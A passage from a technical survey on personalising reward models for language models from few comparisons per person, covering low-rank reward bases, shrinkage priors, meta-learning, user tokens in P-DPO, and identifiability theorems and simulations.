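If person u preferred y⁺ to y⁻, let Δ = e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻) be the difference between the two embeddings. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this answer is σ(Δᵀ V w_u), where σ is the logistic function. Training fits V and the weights w_u of all training participants by maximizing the probability of the observed answers.

Bose and colleagues average the loss within each person before summing across people, so someone with five comparisons influences the basis as much as someone with 500. In *Reward Basis Decomposition*, Eldagla and colleagues weight every comparison equally, which gives more influence to people who answered more. Weighting people equally gives short, noisy histories more influence over the basis functions that everyone shares, though it sounds fairer.

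Training is awkward because V and w_u multiply each other. With either one fixed, finding the other is a standard regression, but the joint problem has many local optima. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the results of their model, PReF, varied a lot with the random starting point. They now get a starting point by applying singular value decomposition to a table of people by response pairs, filled with the observed answers, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table. They then refine this first guess by maximum likelihood. The method works best when several people have judged the same pairs, since otherwise the rows of the table don't overlap.

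Fitting a new person is much easier:

- Calculate the embeddings of the responses that the person compared.
- Multiply each Δ by the fixed V, which turns each comparison into K numbers.
- Run a logistic regression on these rows of numbers to find the K weights.

The regression can still fit noise when V is fixed. If a person decided 16 comparisons by tossing a coin, there would be a 50% chance that some set of eight weights, with either sign allowed, could reproduce all 16 choices.

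A system that can choose its questions may learn more from each answer. People who rate ordinary responses, as in PRISM, may answer many questions about one taste and none about another. PReF adds up the Fisher information from a person's answers in a matrix and uses it to find the combination of basis functions they have revealed least about. A language model then writes two responses that differ in that combination, and the person chooses between them. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 such questions are enough to determine a person's weights.

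### Counting the parameters

With a 4,096-dimensional embedding and eight basis functions, V contains 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, and each person adds eight. A separate linear model on the same embedding needs 4,096 numbers per person.

| People | Low-rank model, K = 8 | Separate linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,776 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 32,832 | 32,768 |
| 9 | 32,840 | 36,864 |
| 1,000 | 40,768 | 4,096,000 |
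| Each new person | 8 | 4,096 |

The low-rank model has fewer parameters than separate models once there are nine or more people, and 100 times fewer with 1,000 people. The last row matters most for estimating individuals, because it shows that the low-rank model has 512 times fewer parameters to estimate from a new person's answers. The comparison favors separate models, because training a whole reward model for each person, including the model that supplies these embeddings, would require about eight billion parameters per person.

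Eight weights per person are still a lot to estimate from a few comparisons. By the approximate shrinkage formula, if each taste has a standard deviation of 1, 15 comparisons spread evenly over eight independent tastes recover about 32% of the personal variance. With two tastes, they would recover 65%. A smaller K therefore makes each weight easier to estimate but leaves more kinds of taste out of the model.

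### Non-negative weights and opposite tastes

LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so each person's utility function is a weighted average of the basis functions.

This rule makes it impossible to represent two people with opposite tastes when there is only one basis function. Let v be the single column of V, and suppose Ann prefers the formal response in a pair while Ben prefers the casual one. With Δ as the formal embedding minus the casual one, the model needs

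w_Ann · (Δᵀv) > 0 and w_Ben · (Δᵀv) < 0

Both people's weights multiply the same number, Δᵀv, so if neither weight is negative, the two products can't have opposite signs. Under LoRe's full rule, both weights equal one when there is a single column, so the model can't represent personal differences. If the weights can have either sign, Ann can have +1 and Ben −1, and one column is enough. In an artificial population that Eldagla and colleagues built with opposing tastes, LoRe with one column was right 51% of the time and their signed model 89%.

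Adding the column −v solves the problem for LoRe. With weights a and 1 − a on v and −v, the weighted sum is (2a − 1)v, which runs from −v to v as a goes from 0 to 1. More generally, K + 1 columns with non-negative weights can represent the same tastes as K columns with signed weights, up to a maximum strength, if training makes the columns point in suitably different directions. The restriction is therefore severe with one column but minor with eight.

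Requiring the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one also keeps the estimate finite, whereas unpenalised signed weights diverge whenever they can reproduce all of a person's answers. But the estimate can still be extreme. LoRe's published rule for new people has no penalty, so after one comparison the best fit puts all the weight on the basis function that most favours the chosen response over the rejected one. Stopping the optimiser early would make the weights less extreme.

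*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of weights to average prototypes, which are shared examples of possible tastes. In one version, each prototype is an ideal response, represented as a point in the embedding space, and a person's ideal is a weighted average of these points. A shared neural network transforms both the person's ideal and the response being judged, and the person's utility for that response falls as the squared distance between the two transformed points grows.

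Mixing prototypes produces different preferences from mixing linear reward functions. Suppose one of PAL's prototypes is a very short response, another is a very long one, and distance measures only the difference in length. Someone with equal weights on both prefers a response of medium length. In a linear model with one function that rewards length and another that penalises it, equal weights make that person indifferent to length. PAL's approach is more natural for qualities that people can have too much of. A second version of PAL replaces the ideal points with directions that depend on the prompt, so a person can want brevity in a recipe and detail in a legal answer. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of LoRe with a particular kind of basis function.

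Reward Basis Decomposition, the model of Eldagla and colleagues, allows weights of either sign and divides them into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Everyone shares w̄, so V w̄ is the population term, and V δ_u is person u's personal term. Setting every δ_u to zero gives the population-only control. LoRe and PAL have no such division, so analysts who want a population term have to construct one, for example by averaging people's weights. A drawback of the signed weights is that many different sets of columns give identical predictions, so an individual column has no fixed meaning.

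| Model | Limits on a person's weights | Columns or prototypes needed for opposite tastes | A new person before any answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Non-negative, sum to one | 2 | Weights undetermined |
| PAL | Non-negative, sum to one | 2 | Average of the training participants |
| PReF | Either sign, with a penalty on size | 1 | Indifferent between all responses |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Either sign, with a penalty on the personal term | 1 | Population term |

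### A ridge penalty is a Gaussian prior

PReF and Reward Basis Decomposition both use a ridge penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. In its simplest form, the fit for one person minimises

−Σ log σ(Δᵀ V(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ‖δ_u‖²

where the sum runs over the person's comparisons and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A hierarchical model leads to the same formula. Suppose that each component of δ_u comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The prior density of δ_u is then proportional to exp(−‖δ_u‖²/2τ²). Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the person's answers. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

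−Σ log σ(Δᵀ V(w̄ + δ_u)) + ‖δ_u‖²/(2τ²) + constant

The two expressions have the same minimum when λ = 1/(2τ²). The ridge estimate is therefore the most probable value of the person's tastes under a Gaussian prior, and these models shrink people towards the population term as random-effects models do. Since the population term carries as much weight as roughly 4/τ² of the person's own comparisons, a penalty of λ carries as much weight as roughly 8λ of them.

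A random-effects model sets the strength of shrinkage by estimating τ from the answers, while users of ridge penalties usually try several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts a validation set. Eldagla and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 10 and chose 0.01 for the population term and 10, the strongest penalty in the range, for the personal terms.

Their λ can't be used directly in the formula above, because they average the loss over comparisons and the penalty over people. They also penalise V δ_u instead of δ_u, so the penalty doesn't depend on the choice of basis for the column space of V. After rescaling, the prior variance is 1/(2λn), where n is the average number of comparisons per person. PRISM has roughly a tenth as many comparisons per person as Community Alignment, so the same λ corresponds to about ten times as much variance in taste on PRISM.

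Estimates also depend on the point towards which a penalty shrinks people. PReF penalises the whole weight vector, so it pulls a new person towards zero, which means indifference. Suppose people on average prefer formal to casual writing by a utility gap of 2, and a new person chooses the casual response once. With τ = 1, a prior centred on zero gives a 40% chance that they will choose formal writing next time, while a prior centred on the population average gives 77%. Most people in this population who choose the casual response once still usually prefer formal writing, so the second estimate suits them better, but the first is better for someone who really prefers casual writing.

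### A distribution over each person's weights

Ridge regression returns a single estimate without a measure of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* instead represents each person by a normal distribution. A small neural network, the encoder, takes one comparison at a time and produces a mean and a variance in a shared space of preferences. The method then combines a person's comparisons, giving more weight to those with a smaller variance. For example, if one comparison gives a mean of 2 with variance 1 and another gives −1 with variance 4, the combined mean is 1.4 and the combined variance is 0.8.

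Each basis function has a normal distribution in the same space. The model measures the distance between the person's distribution and each basis function's, counting differences in both means and standard deviations, and gives closer functions larger weights. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Estimating a new person's weights requires no regression, because the encoder has already learned from other people how to turn answers into weights. During training, a penalty keeps people's distributions close to those of the basis functions, which is a form of shrinkage towards common tastes.

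The variance is an incomplete measure of doubt because it falls with every answer, whether or not the answers agree, unless the encoder happens to assign a high variance to the individual comparisons. In the example, the combined variance would still be 0.8 if the second comparison had given 2 instead of −1.

A further adjustment makes training predictions more cautious when the basis functions disagree. Suppose two functions with equal weights give utility gaps of 3 and −1 for a pair. The average gap of 1 would normally mean a probability of 73%, but the adjusted loss uses about 65%. This helps if the equal weights reflect ignorance about the person, but the adjustment is just as large even when hundreds of answers have shown that the person cares equally about the qualities the two functions measure.

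### A starting point trained for fast adaptation

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep a single estimate per person but train the point from which its fitting starts. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses two basis functions and a shared set of starting weights, w₀. Training alternates between two loops:

- In the inner loop, the model takes a small part of one person's comparisons and moves that person's weights a single step from w₀ to fit them better.
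- In the outer loop, it tests the adjusted weights on the person's other comparisons, and changes w₀ and the basis functions so that the same small step would have worked better.

Fitting the model to a new person starts at w₀ and takes one or a few steps. With an ordinary gradient step, each comparison moves the weights by α(1 − p)z, where α is the step size, p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, and z contains the differences between the two responses' basis scores. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 90% therefore moves the weights a ninth as far as one to which it gave 10%.

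Stopping gradient descent after a few steps also shrinks the estimate toward its starting point. Grant, Finn and colleagues showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) that, for linear regression, stopping early gives exactly the most probable estimate under a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point. For logistic models, the match is only approximate. With one weight, step size α and a loss of curvature h, k steps cover a share 1 − (1 − αh)ᵏ of the distance from the start to the best fit. If αh is 0.2, one step covers 20% and five steps cover 67%.

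For a single step, the matching prior variance is α/(1 − αh), or roughly α when the steps are small. Cai and colleagues use a step size of 0.001 on PRISM, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.03 in each weight. This is a rough guide because they use the Adam optimiser, which rescales steps, but it suggests that people's weights stay very close to w₀ and that personal differences matter only if the basis functions have large outputs.

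The implied prior variance also grows with the number of answers, because h does. It shouldn't, since how much tastes vary in a population doesn't depend on how many questions one person has answered. With α = 0.2 and near-even choices, the implied variance is 0.27 for five comparisons and 0.8 for 15.

To avoid neglecting people with unusual tastes, the outer loop gives extra weight to people whose answers the model still predicts badly after the inner step. Someone whose loss is at the batch median gets a weight of 0.5, and someone whose loss is higher by 1 gets 0.88. Cai and colleagues describe hard-to-learn users as having "unique or inconsistent feedback", but the weighting doesn't separate the two. A person who clicks at random always has a high loss, so the extra weight may also go to response noise.

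### User tokens inside the language model

Personalised direct preference optimisation, or P-DPO, does without a separate reward model. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The trained model π then implies a utility for each response, which up to a constant for each prompt is

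β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π₀ is the model before this training and β is a scaling constant. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, make this utility personal by placing a few learned vectors, called user tokens, in front of the prompt. The model processes them like words, but they contain whatever numbers best predict that user's choices.

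In one version, each person's tokens are the sum of a generic set, e₀, and a personal offset. In a language model with 4,096-dimensional inputs, ten tokens require 40,960 numbers per person, ten times as many as a separate linear reward model. A low-rank version reduces this to K weights per person, which combine K shared sets of tokens. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues used this low-rank version, with ten tokens per person, to train a model on the PRISM participants' answers.

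Low rank means something different here than in LoRe. The tokens are a weighted sum of shared tokens, but they then pass through every layer of the language model, which can combine them with the prompt in complicated ways, so the resulting utility function need not be a weighted sum of a few shared functions. For instance, a user token could make responses blunter when the prompt asks for criticism and warmer when it mentions grief. A single fixed basis function would have to encode that pattern for everyone in advance.

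P-DPO computes the loss on each comparison twice, once with the person's own tokens and once with the generic ones, and adds the two losses. The generic tokens learn what people have in common and so serve as the population term. Training also updates the language model's weights, which can learn common preferences too, leaving the tokens to represent the differences between people.

Someone who joins later gets only the generic tokens, unless they describe themselves in words or the developer trains new tokens for them. Their first few comparisons therefore have no effect on their own, whereas LoRe or Reward Basis Decomposition can use a short regression to estimate personal weights from the same comparisons.

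## Mathematical results on what a few comparisons per person can identify

A model fitted to a few answers per person can be used to estimate the distribution of preferences in a population, for example how many people like casual writing and how strongly, or the preferences of a particular person. A large sample can determine the distribution while leaving each member's preferences almost undetermined, and some properties of both cannot be identified however many people take part.

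### One answer each, or two

Suppose half of a population chooses a formal response, A, and the other half a casual one, B. Everybody may be undecided and pick at random, or there may be two camps with firm and opposite preferences. As in the earlier example with 90% choosing A, these populations look the same if each person answers once, but not if each person answers the same question twice.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) add a third possibility in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* People may consider the two responses tied or impossible to compare, but pick one at random because the survey requires a choice.

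| Population | A, if asked once | A twice | One of each | B twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone undecided | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone sees a tie | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

To treat the general case, they count A as +1 and B as −1 and describe each question by three numbers. The average answer is μ. Each person also has an average of their own, and τ is the variance of these averages across people, so it measures stable disagreement. The share of answers that would be neither A nor B in a survey that allowed it is α. Saravanan and colleagues proved that one answer each determines μ but not the other two (unless everybody gives the same answer). Any τ and α that satisfy

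α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

fit the data equally well. If 90% choose A, for instance, μ is 0.8 and τ can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.36. Two answers per person determine τ:

share of pairs of people who disagree − share of people who contradict themselves = τ/2

In the population with two firm camps, two people disagree half of the time and each person always gives the same answer, so τ is 1. If μ is already well known, asking 400 people the question twice is enough to estimate τ with a standard error of at most 0.05. Telling undecided people apart from those who see a tie requires a "no preference" button, because no number of repeats can distinguish them.

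The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their tastes, and memory easily violates this assumption. Suppose nobody has a preference, but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. Only 25% of people contradict themselves, so the formula gives a τ of 0.5 when the true value is zero.

### What t answers reveal about a population

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, extended this reasoning to any number of answers. Person i answers the same question t times, choosing A with probability pᵢ each time, and the aim is to recover the distribution of p across people. Tian and colleagues proved that the answers identify only the first t moments of this distribution, which are the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ.

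The average of p² equals the expected share of pairs of answers by the same person in which both answers are A. Triples give the average of p³, and so on. The sequence stops at t because the probability of any given number of As among t answers is a polynomial in p of degree t, so its average over the population depends only on the first t moments.

Two invented populations show what this leaves out. In one, half of the people choose A 75% of the time and half choose it 25% of the time. In the other, three quarters choose A half the time, an eighth always choose A and an eighth always choose B. The two distributions have the same first three moments, so three answers per person can't distinguish them, however many people answer. With four answers each, 32.0% of the first population and 34.4% of the second would give the same answer every time. That difference would reach two standard errors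 with about 1,600 people.

The same ambiguity affects estimates for individuals. If someone who has chosen A three times out of three comes from the population with mild leanings, there is a 96% chance that they lean towards A and a 73% chance that they will choose it again. If they come from the mostly undecided population, there is a 57% chance that they always choose A and a 43% chance that they have no preference.

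Tian and colleagues measure error by the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which people's values of p would have to change to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. Their method has an error of at most π/t plus a term that shrinks as more people answer, and they proved that no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t). The constants are too loose for surveys. With five answers, π/t is 0.63, but assuming that everybody has a p of 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. With seven, the remaining term becomes small only with billions of people. The useful result is that doubling the number of answers per person roughly halves the error.

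The obvious method is to estimate each person's p by the share of times they chose A, then draw a histogram of these shares. If everyone is undecided and answers twice, a quarter of the estimates are 0, half are 0.5 and a quarter are 1. The histogram shows two extreme camps that don't exist, and its error is 0.25 however many people answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) puts this method's error at order 1/√t, where t is the number of answers per person. It proves that maximum likelihood, applied to the whole distribution at once, reaches order 1/t as long as t is at most of the order of log N, where N is the number of people. For somewhat larger t the rate is 1/√(t log N), so going from 1,500 people to a million lowers it by only about a quarter.

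Tian and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the distribution as a prior for individuals. If all four patterns of two answers are equally common, nearly everyone must have a p close to 0.5, including people who chose A twice. Using this prior shrinks individual estimates without assuming that tastes follow a normal distribution.

Both theorems require a person's repeated answers to one question to be independent and to have the same probability p. Answers in PRISM and Community Alignment almost never meet that condition, because raters judge a new set of responses every time. Even when a question is repeated, p may drift as the person tires or changes their mind about the task.

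### Two different questions per person

Asking a person different questions can replace repeating the same one if a model links the answers. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the response's known embedding. They also assume that each person's weights form a vector of length one, and that the analyst can generate pairs of responses whose embeddings differ in any direction.

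Under these assumptions, one comparison per person identifies the average of everyone's weights. This is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to show what people disagree about. Suppose half of one population loves formality and half hates it, while another population is split the same way over brevity. Every question splits each population in half, so one answer per person can't distinguish the two populations.

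Two answers from each person can show whether people differ over formality or brevity. For example, each person could choose first between a formal, short response and a casual, long one, and then between a formal, long response and a casual, short one. People who differ over formality would choose formal twice or casual twice, while people who differ over brevity would choose short twice or long twice. Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, including moments of every order. Two answers identify more here than in the setting of Tian and colleagues because the questions cover every direction and the linear model uses the same weights to relate a person's answers to different questions.

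Two answers leave a person's preferences nearly unknown. If the two questions test perpendicular directions, a quarter of all possible weight vectors agree with both answers, whatever the number of dimensions.

Ge and colleagues extend their results for two or more comparisons to noisy answers, such as those of the Bradley–Terry model, so inconsistent answers alone don't invalidate the results. Raters are more likely to violate the assumption that each person applies the same weights to every prompt, for instance by wanting short recipes but detailed legal answers.

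### The low-rank bound

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, studied how many comparisons it takes to estimate each person's utilities, and not only their distribution. They represented the utilities of d₁ people for d₂ items as a table of rank r. Such a table needs about r numbers for each person and each item, so it has about r(d₁ + d₂) unknowns, or r(1 + d₂/d₁) per person. Park and colleagues proved that, under the Bradley–Terry model, roughly this many comparisons per person are necessary. They also proved that log²(d₁ + d₂) times as many are sufficient for a method that penalises tables of high rank.

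| People | Items | Lower bound per person, rank 5 | Upper bound per person, rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 10 | 640 |
| 15,000 | 1,500 | 5.5 | 520 |
| 1,500 | 60,000 | 205 | 25,000 |

These figures leave out constants that the theorems don't specify, so they are useful for comparing cases but are a poor guide to how many comparisons a survey needs. The same kind of formula gives about 55,000 comparisons per person for 1,500 items when each person is modelled separately. Using other people's answers therefore greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed from each person, but the lower bound never falls below r, because a person's own r numbers can't be learned from other people's answers alone.

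Ten comparisons per person is also only the minimum at which learning becomes possible. The lower bound on the error is proportional to √(r(d₁ + d₂)/m), where m is the total number of comparisons. With ten comparisons per person, the square root equals 1, and reducing it to 0.1 takes a thousand per person.

The last row of the table resembles language-model data, in which each of 1,500 people might judge 40 responses that nobody else sees. A model that treats every response as a separate item cannot work on such data. The earlier low-rank example instead computes each response's description from its text. It has 32,768 shared unknowns, or about 22 per person, plus eight more for each person. About 30 comparisons per person would match the number of unknowns, but no theorem guarantees that this is enough.

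Park and colleagues assume that comparisons are spread fairly evenly over people and items. PRISM participants write their own prompts, which breaks this assumption. Someone who asks only about politics, for example, reveals nothing about their taste in recipes. The bounds also apply only to the average error over all people and items, so a method can meet them while being badly wrong about a small group with unusual tastes.

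### Fewer comparisons than dimensions

A stricter limit applies when the analyst also has to learn how people perceive the options. In an ideal-point model, each person has a favourite point in a d-dimensional space and prefers options closer to it. Everybody shares a metric, which determines how much each feature and each pair of features contributes to distance. The metric contains D = d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) showed in *One for All* that K people need to give at least d + D/K comparisons each on average. The d comparisons are for the person's own ideal point, and D/K is their share of those needed for the metric. For ten dimensions and 55 people, that is 11 each. With enough people, the metric adds almost nothing to the number each person must give, but the d comparisons for the ideal point are still needed.

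Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) proved in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that, in general, even the metric alone can't be learned from people who each give d comparisons or fewer. This holds even with infinitely many people who report exactly how much closer one option is than the other, because every possible metric would still fit all the data.

One dimension is enough to see why. Let the only feature be length in pages, let M be the shared weight on length and let u be a person's ideal length. The person compares a one-page text with a three-page text and reports the difference between the squared distances:

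M(1 − u)² − M(3 − u)² = M(4u − 8)

If they report −4, then M = 1 with u = 1 fits, but so does M = 2 with u = 1.5, or M = 4 with u = 1.75. Each additional person adds one equation and another unknown u, so adding people doesn't make the problem easier. A second comparison from the same person, say of three pages with five, would settle it, because the first pair of values predicts a report of −12 and the second predicts −20.

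This is compatible with the finding of Ge and colleagues that two comparisons reveal a whole distribution in any number of dimensions, because the two papers make different assumptions. Wang and colleagues put no restriction on the ideal points, whereas Ge and colleagues treat people as draws from one distribution and choose the questions themselves. Suppose, for example, that M is 1 and everybody's ideal length is one page. Half of the people compare one page with three, and the other half compare three with five. An analyst who wrongly assumes that M is 2 will infer an ideal of 1.5 pages in the first half and 2.5 in the second. If the questions were assigned at random, this difference would be strong evidence that the assumed M is wrong. Hierarchical models can use this information, but it is unreliable when people choose their own prompts, because people who like long texts may also ask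 for them.

Wang and colleagues found that a few comparisons per person can also be enough when the options fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways, because each person can then answer questions within one group. When a group varies in r dimensions, r + 1 comparisons per person are enough to learn the metric within that group, given enough people and error-free reports. The analyst then combines the metrics from the different groups. In simulations with noisy binary answers, ten dimensions and 80 one-dimensional groups, two comparisons per person recovered the metric well. Recovery got worse as the simulated options fit their groups less closely.

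The method still doesn't locate anyone's ideal point. For example, someone who compares recipes that differ only in length reveals only how long they like recipes to be. The method also requires everyone to perceive differences in the same way, which is the assumption raters are most likely to break. Two contracts may look very different to a lawyer but nearly identical to anyone else.

### Diversity among users

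If everyone in a low-rank model's training data gives equal weight to formality and brevity, their answers identify only the sum of the two functions. Adding more people with the same tastes doesn't help separate the functions, but adding even one person who cares only about formality would.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) applies this idea to a system that repeatedly recommends responses, observes choices and refits a low-rank reward model. Regret is the utility users lose when the system's top-ranked response isn't their favourite. According to Kang, total regret stays bounded if and only if the users' weight vectors span every direction of the shared functions that could change somebody's best response. Otherwise, it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Weights that vary in all directions are enough to meet this condition.

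The theorem also requires a fixed set of users, a correctly specified model and a minimum gap in utility between each user's best response and the runner-up. The gap ensures that if two candidate models give every user almost the same utilities, they also recommend the same responses. An error in the shared functions that no user's answers could reveal would then change nobody's recommendation, and it is hard to see how the diversity condition could fail. Diversity matters more for people who join later with tastes that no earlier user had, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

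Raters' preferences are unlikely to have this gap, because a language model can produce many variations on a good response, and most people would be indifferent between many of them. Kang's simulations also use far more than a few answers per person. In the online experiment, ten users shared 400,000 rounds, so each gave about 40,000 answers.

### Strong tastes and consistent answers

Collecting answers from more people doesn't separate strong tastes from consistent answers, the problem seen earlier with the careful and the hurried person. A person's utility can be written as α(β · x), where x contains the features of an option, β the person's tastes and α their consistency, which economists call scale. The probability of a choice depends only on the product αβ. Someone with α = 1 and tastes of 2 and 1 therefore has the same choice probabilities as someone with α = 2 and tastes of 1 and 0.5.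 Either person's answers can show that the first taste is twice as strong as the second, but not how strong either taste is.

Repeating a comparison doesn't help distinguish a person who cares a lot about formality but reads carelessly from one who cares a little but reads closely. If both choose the formal response 73% of the time, both will give the same answer twice 61% of the time.

Some economists tried to separate scale from tastes by giving α its own random distribution across people, alongside the one for tastes. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argued in 2012 that this can't work. A mixed logit with correlated tastes already allows α to vary, since a high α makes all of a person's coefficients large. The newer models often fit better because the product of two distributions has a more flexible shape, not because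 they isolate scale.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, consider a hypothetical estimated correlation of 0.3 between people's responses to rebates and to cheap loans for buying efficient appliances. People who like one incentive may also like the other, people who hate borrowing may prefer rebates, and some people may be more consistent in their choices. The data show only the combined effect of these differences. The popular generalised multinomial logit usually replaces all the correlations (28 for eight tastes) with a single scale parameter, which then captures correlation from every source.

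Ignoring scale distorts estimates of disagreement. Suppose everyone cares equally about formality and brevity, but both coefficients are 2 for the careful half of the population and 0.5 for the hurried half. If a model with independent personal terms reproduces the two values of each coefficient, it implies that half of the population has one coefficient of 2 and one of 0.5. Those people would disagree about which quality matters more, when in fact everyone weights the two equally. Adding a population term can make individual estimates misleading too. The average coefficient on formality is 1.25, so a hurried person gets a personal term of −0.75, which looks like a relative dislike of formal writing.

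Extra data can sometimes help. Hess and Rose allow for models that tie α to something measured, such as the complexity of the choice, or that estimate it jointly from a separate set of questions. Even then, a low α doesn't necessarily mean that a person was careless. Hess and Train define scale by the influence of factors outside the model, so a person who judges only factual accuracy will look erratic in a model that includes only formality and brevity. Raters plainly violate the usual simplifying assumption that α is the same for everyone.

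### Rotated basis functions

Low-rank models have another ambiguity that survives any amount of data. In the earlier notation, a person's utility function is Vw. For any invertible matrix A,

Vw = (VA)(A⁻¹w)

so the columns of VA, with new weights for everyone, give identical predictions. Take the two people from the earlier example, with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) on formality and brevity. We can replace the functions with formality plus brevity and formality minus brevity. The weights become (0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, −0.2). The two people differed on both functions before, and now they agree completely on one of them. Neither description is more correct.

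A penalty on the size of the weights and basis functions, like the one Park and colleagues use in their faster algorithm, rules out some of the possible solutions but doesn't leave only one. Rotating the weights and functions together leaves their sizes unchanged, so the penalty is the same for every rotation. Requiring each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one rules out many of these rotations. Analysts can also pick a convention, such as ordering perpendicular functions by how much people's weights on them vary. This makes results reproducible, but the functions needn't be psychologically real. Predicted utilities don't depend on the rotation, so comparing two people by the responses on which the model expects them to disagree is safer than comparing them by their weights.

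Naming the features in advance doesn't guarantee a unique interpretation either. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) gives an example with two cars, one of which is more expensive and more fuel-efficient. One set of coefficients implies that richer buyers prefer cheaper cars, and another implies the opposite, yet both give every buyer the same choice probabilities. Data from more buyers wouldn't resolve this, but adding a third car with a different combination of price and efficiency could.

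### Choosing informative comparisons

The choice of comparisons affects how much a few answers reveal about a person's preferences. Suppose a person has two independent tastes, one of them for formality, each with a standard deviation of 1 across people, and answers ten questions. If all ten pairs differ only in formality, the answers recover 71% of the variance in that taste and none in the other, or 36% overall, according to the approximate shrinkage formula. With five questions on each taste, the same formula gives 56% of the variance in both.

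A larger difference between the two options provides more information only up to a point, and that point depends on the taste being measured. For a person with a taste of 1, a pair that differs by 1 on the feature provides Fisher information of 0.20. A difference of 2 provides 0.42, but a difference of 4 provides only 0.28, because the person's answer is then almost certain in advance.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) deals with this circularity by planning for an average person. It replaces the unknown choice probabilities with equal ones, which for two options is exactly the average under a normal prior centred on zero, and chooses all the questions together to maximise the Fisher information. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the inverse of this information limits the expected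 squared error of a penalised maximum-likelihood estimate, up to a constant. When used to personalise an image generator, the method needed fewer questions than random selection.

The answers came from artificial utility functions and from a language model playing the user, so the results are evidence only that the design works when its assumptions hold. The theorem assumes that a person's answers follow the same choice model whatever the question. Real raters may violate this assumption, because a pair built to differ sharply in one direction can look strange and a long run of such pairs can be tiring.

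A comparison has two possible answers, so ten comparisons can sort people into at most 1,024 types. If people have eight tastes, each at one of three levels, such as dislike, indifference and liking, there are 6,561 possible types. Telling them all apart takes at least 13 comparisons per person, even if the pairs are perfectly chosen and people never make a mistake.

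## Simulations in which the true utilities are known

Researchers cannot measure how far an estimate lies from a real person's true utilities, because they never know those utilities. In a simulation, they draw a utility function for each artificial person, generate answers from it with a choice model, fit an estimator to the answers alone, and compare the estimate with the original function.

Real data allow only indirect checks of estimated utilities, such as held-out accuracy. Suppose someone's utility for formal writing exceeds their utility for casual writing by 1, and a model estimates the gap at 0.2. The person chooses the formal response 73% of the time and the model always predicts that they will, so its held-out accuracy is 73%. A model that estimated the gap correctly would have the same accuracy. The error of 0.8 can be measured only in a simulation, where the true gap is known.

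Simulations also let researchers change one condition at a time, such as the number of answers or the amount of noise. Their weakness is that the simulated people behave as the researcher assumed, and the estimator is often based on the same assumptions.

### Error and the number of choices

Revelt and Train built 50 artificial datasets of 300 customers, who made 1, 10, 20 or 50 choices among three products. Each product had four features. All customers had the same taste for two of the features, while their tastes for the other two followed normal distributions with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the results for the two tastes that varied. The error is the average absolute difference between a customer's estimated and true taste, and the share of personal variance recovered is roughly the square of the estimates' standard deviation.

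| Choices per person | Standard deviation of estimates | Share of personal variance recovered | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.411 and 0.416 | 17% | 0.726 and 0.718 |
| 10 | 0.822 and 0.824 | 68% | 0.442 and 0.448 |
| 20 | 0.890 and 0.883 | 79% | 0.354 and 0.350 |
| 50 | 0.946 and 0.950 | 90% | 0.244 and 0.243 |

The first ten choices reduce the error by about 0.35, the next ten by less than 0.1, and the 30 after that by about 0.11. The recovered shares are slightly lower than those from the approximate shrinkage formula for a single taste, which gives 71% for ten comparisons and 93% for 50. The formula matches the simulation only loosely, because a choice among three products gives more information than a comparison but is used to estimate two tastes instead of one.

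The spread of the estimates again makes them look more accurate than they are. When Revelt and Train fitted a similar model to real customers' choices of electricity supplier, the standard deviation of the estimated tastes for contract length was 84% of the fitted population standard deviation. In the simulation, where the corresponding figure was 82%, the average error was still more than half of what it would have been if every customer had been assigned the population mean.

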